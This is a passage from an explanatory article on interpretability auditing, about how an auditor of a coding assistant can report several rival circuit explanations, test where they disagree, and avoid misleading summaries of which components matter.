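An auditor who can't eliminate rival explanations can report them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers should publish all of them, or a set that probably contains the best one, much as medical researchers report a range for the size of an effect. Even if they don't use the paper's notation, researchers should be able to say which behaviour they are explaining, which explanations they allowed and how they measured error. They should also report how badly the best explanation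 fits, since choosing between several poor explanations is of little use.

The auditor of the coding assistant could start by running her search many times with different random starting points, example files and settings. The 77 circuits for the pronoun task came from varying only the starting point and the order of the data. She would then group the explanations that make the same predictions and look for inputs on which the groups disagree. Running the assistant on those inputs would eliminate some groups, and she could repeat the process until she ran out of useful tests. Her report would list the remaining groups, what each implies about missed security flaws, and which candidates she had excluded by assumption rather than evidence.

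Much of this is feasible. The auditor can reuse the internal values already recorded when she repeats an analysis on different samples of the data. A comparison with randomised networks needs only 20 copies to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Interpreting the explanations would take much longer. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they studied by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they seemed simple.

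Sorting components into those that every explanation includes, those that none includes and those in dispute would shorten the report, but it can lose the most important information. Anani and colleagues' method produces a similar sorting. If one explanation uses pathway A and another uses pathway B, both pathways go on the disputed list. A reader would not learn that at least one of them is necessary, or that disabling either one alone might not be enough.

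Explanations can agree and still be wrong, as in the earlier example of a network with an undiscovered third neuron. The auditor should therefore include some explanations from a different method, and test the full model on new kinds of input even when all her explanations make the same prediction.
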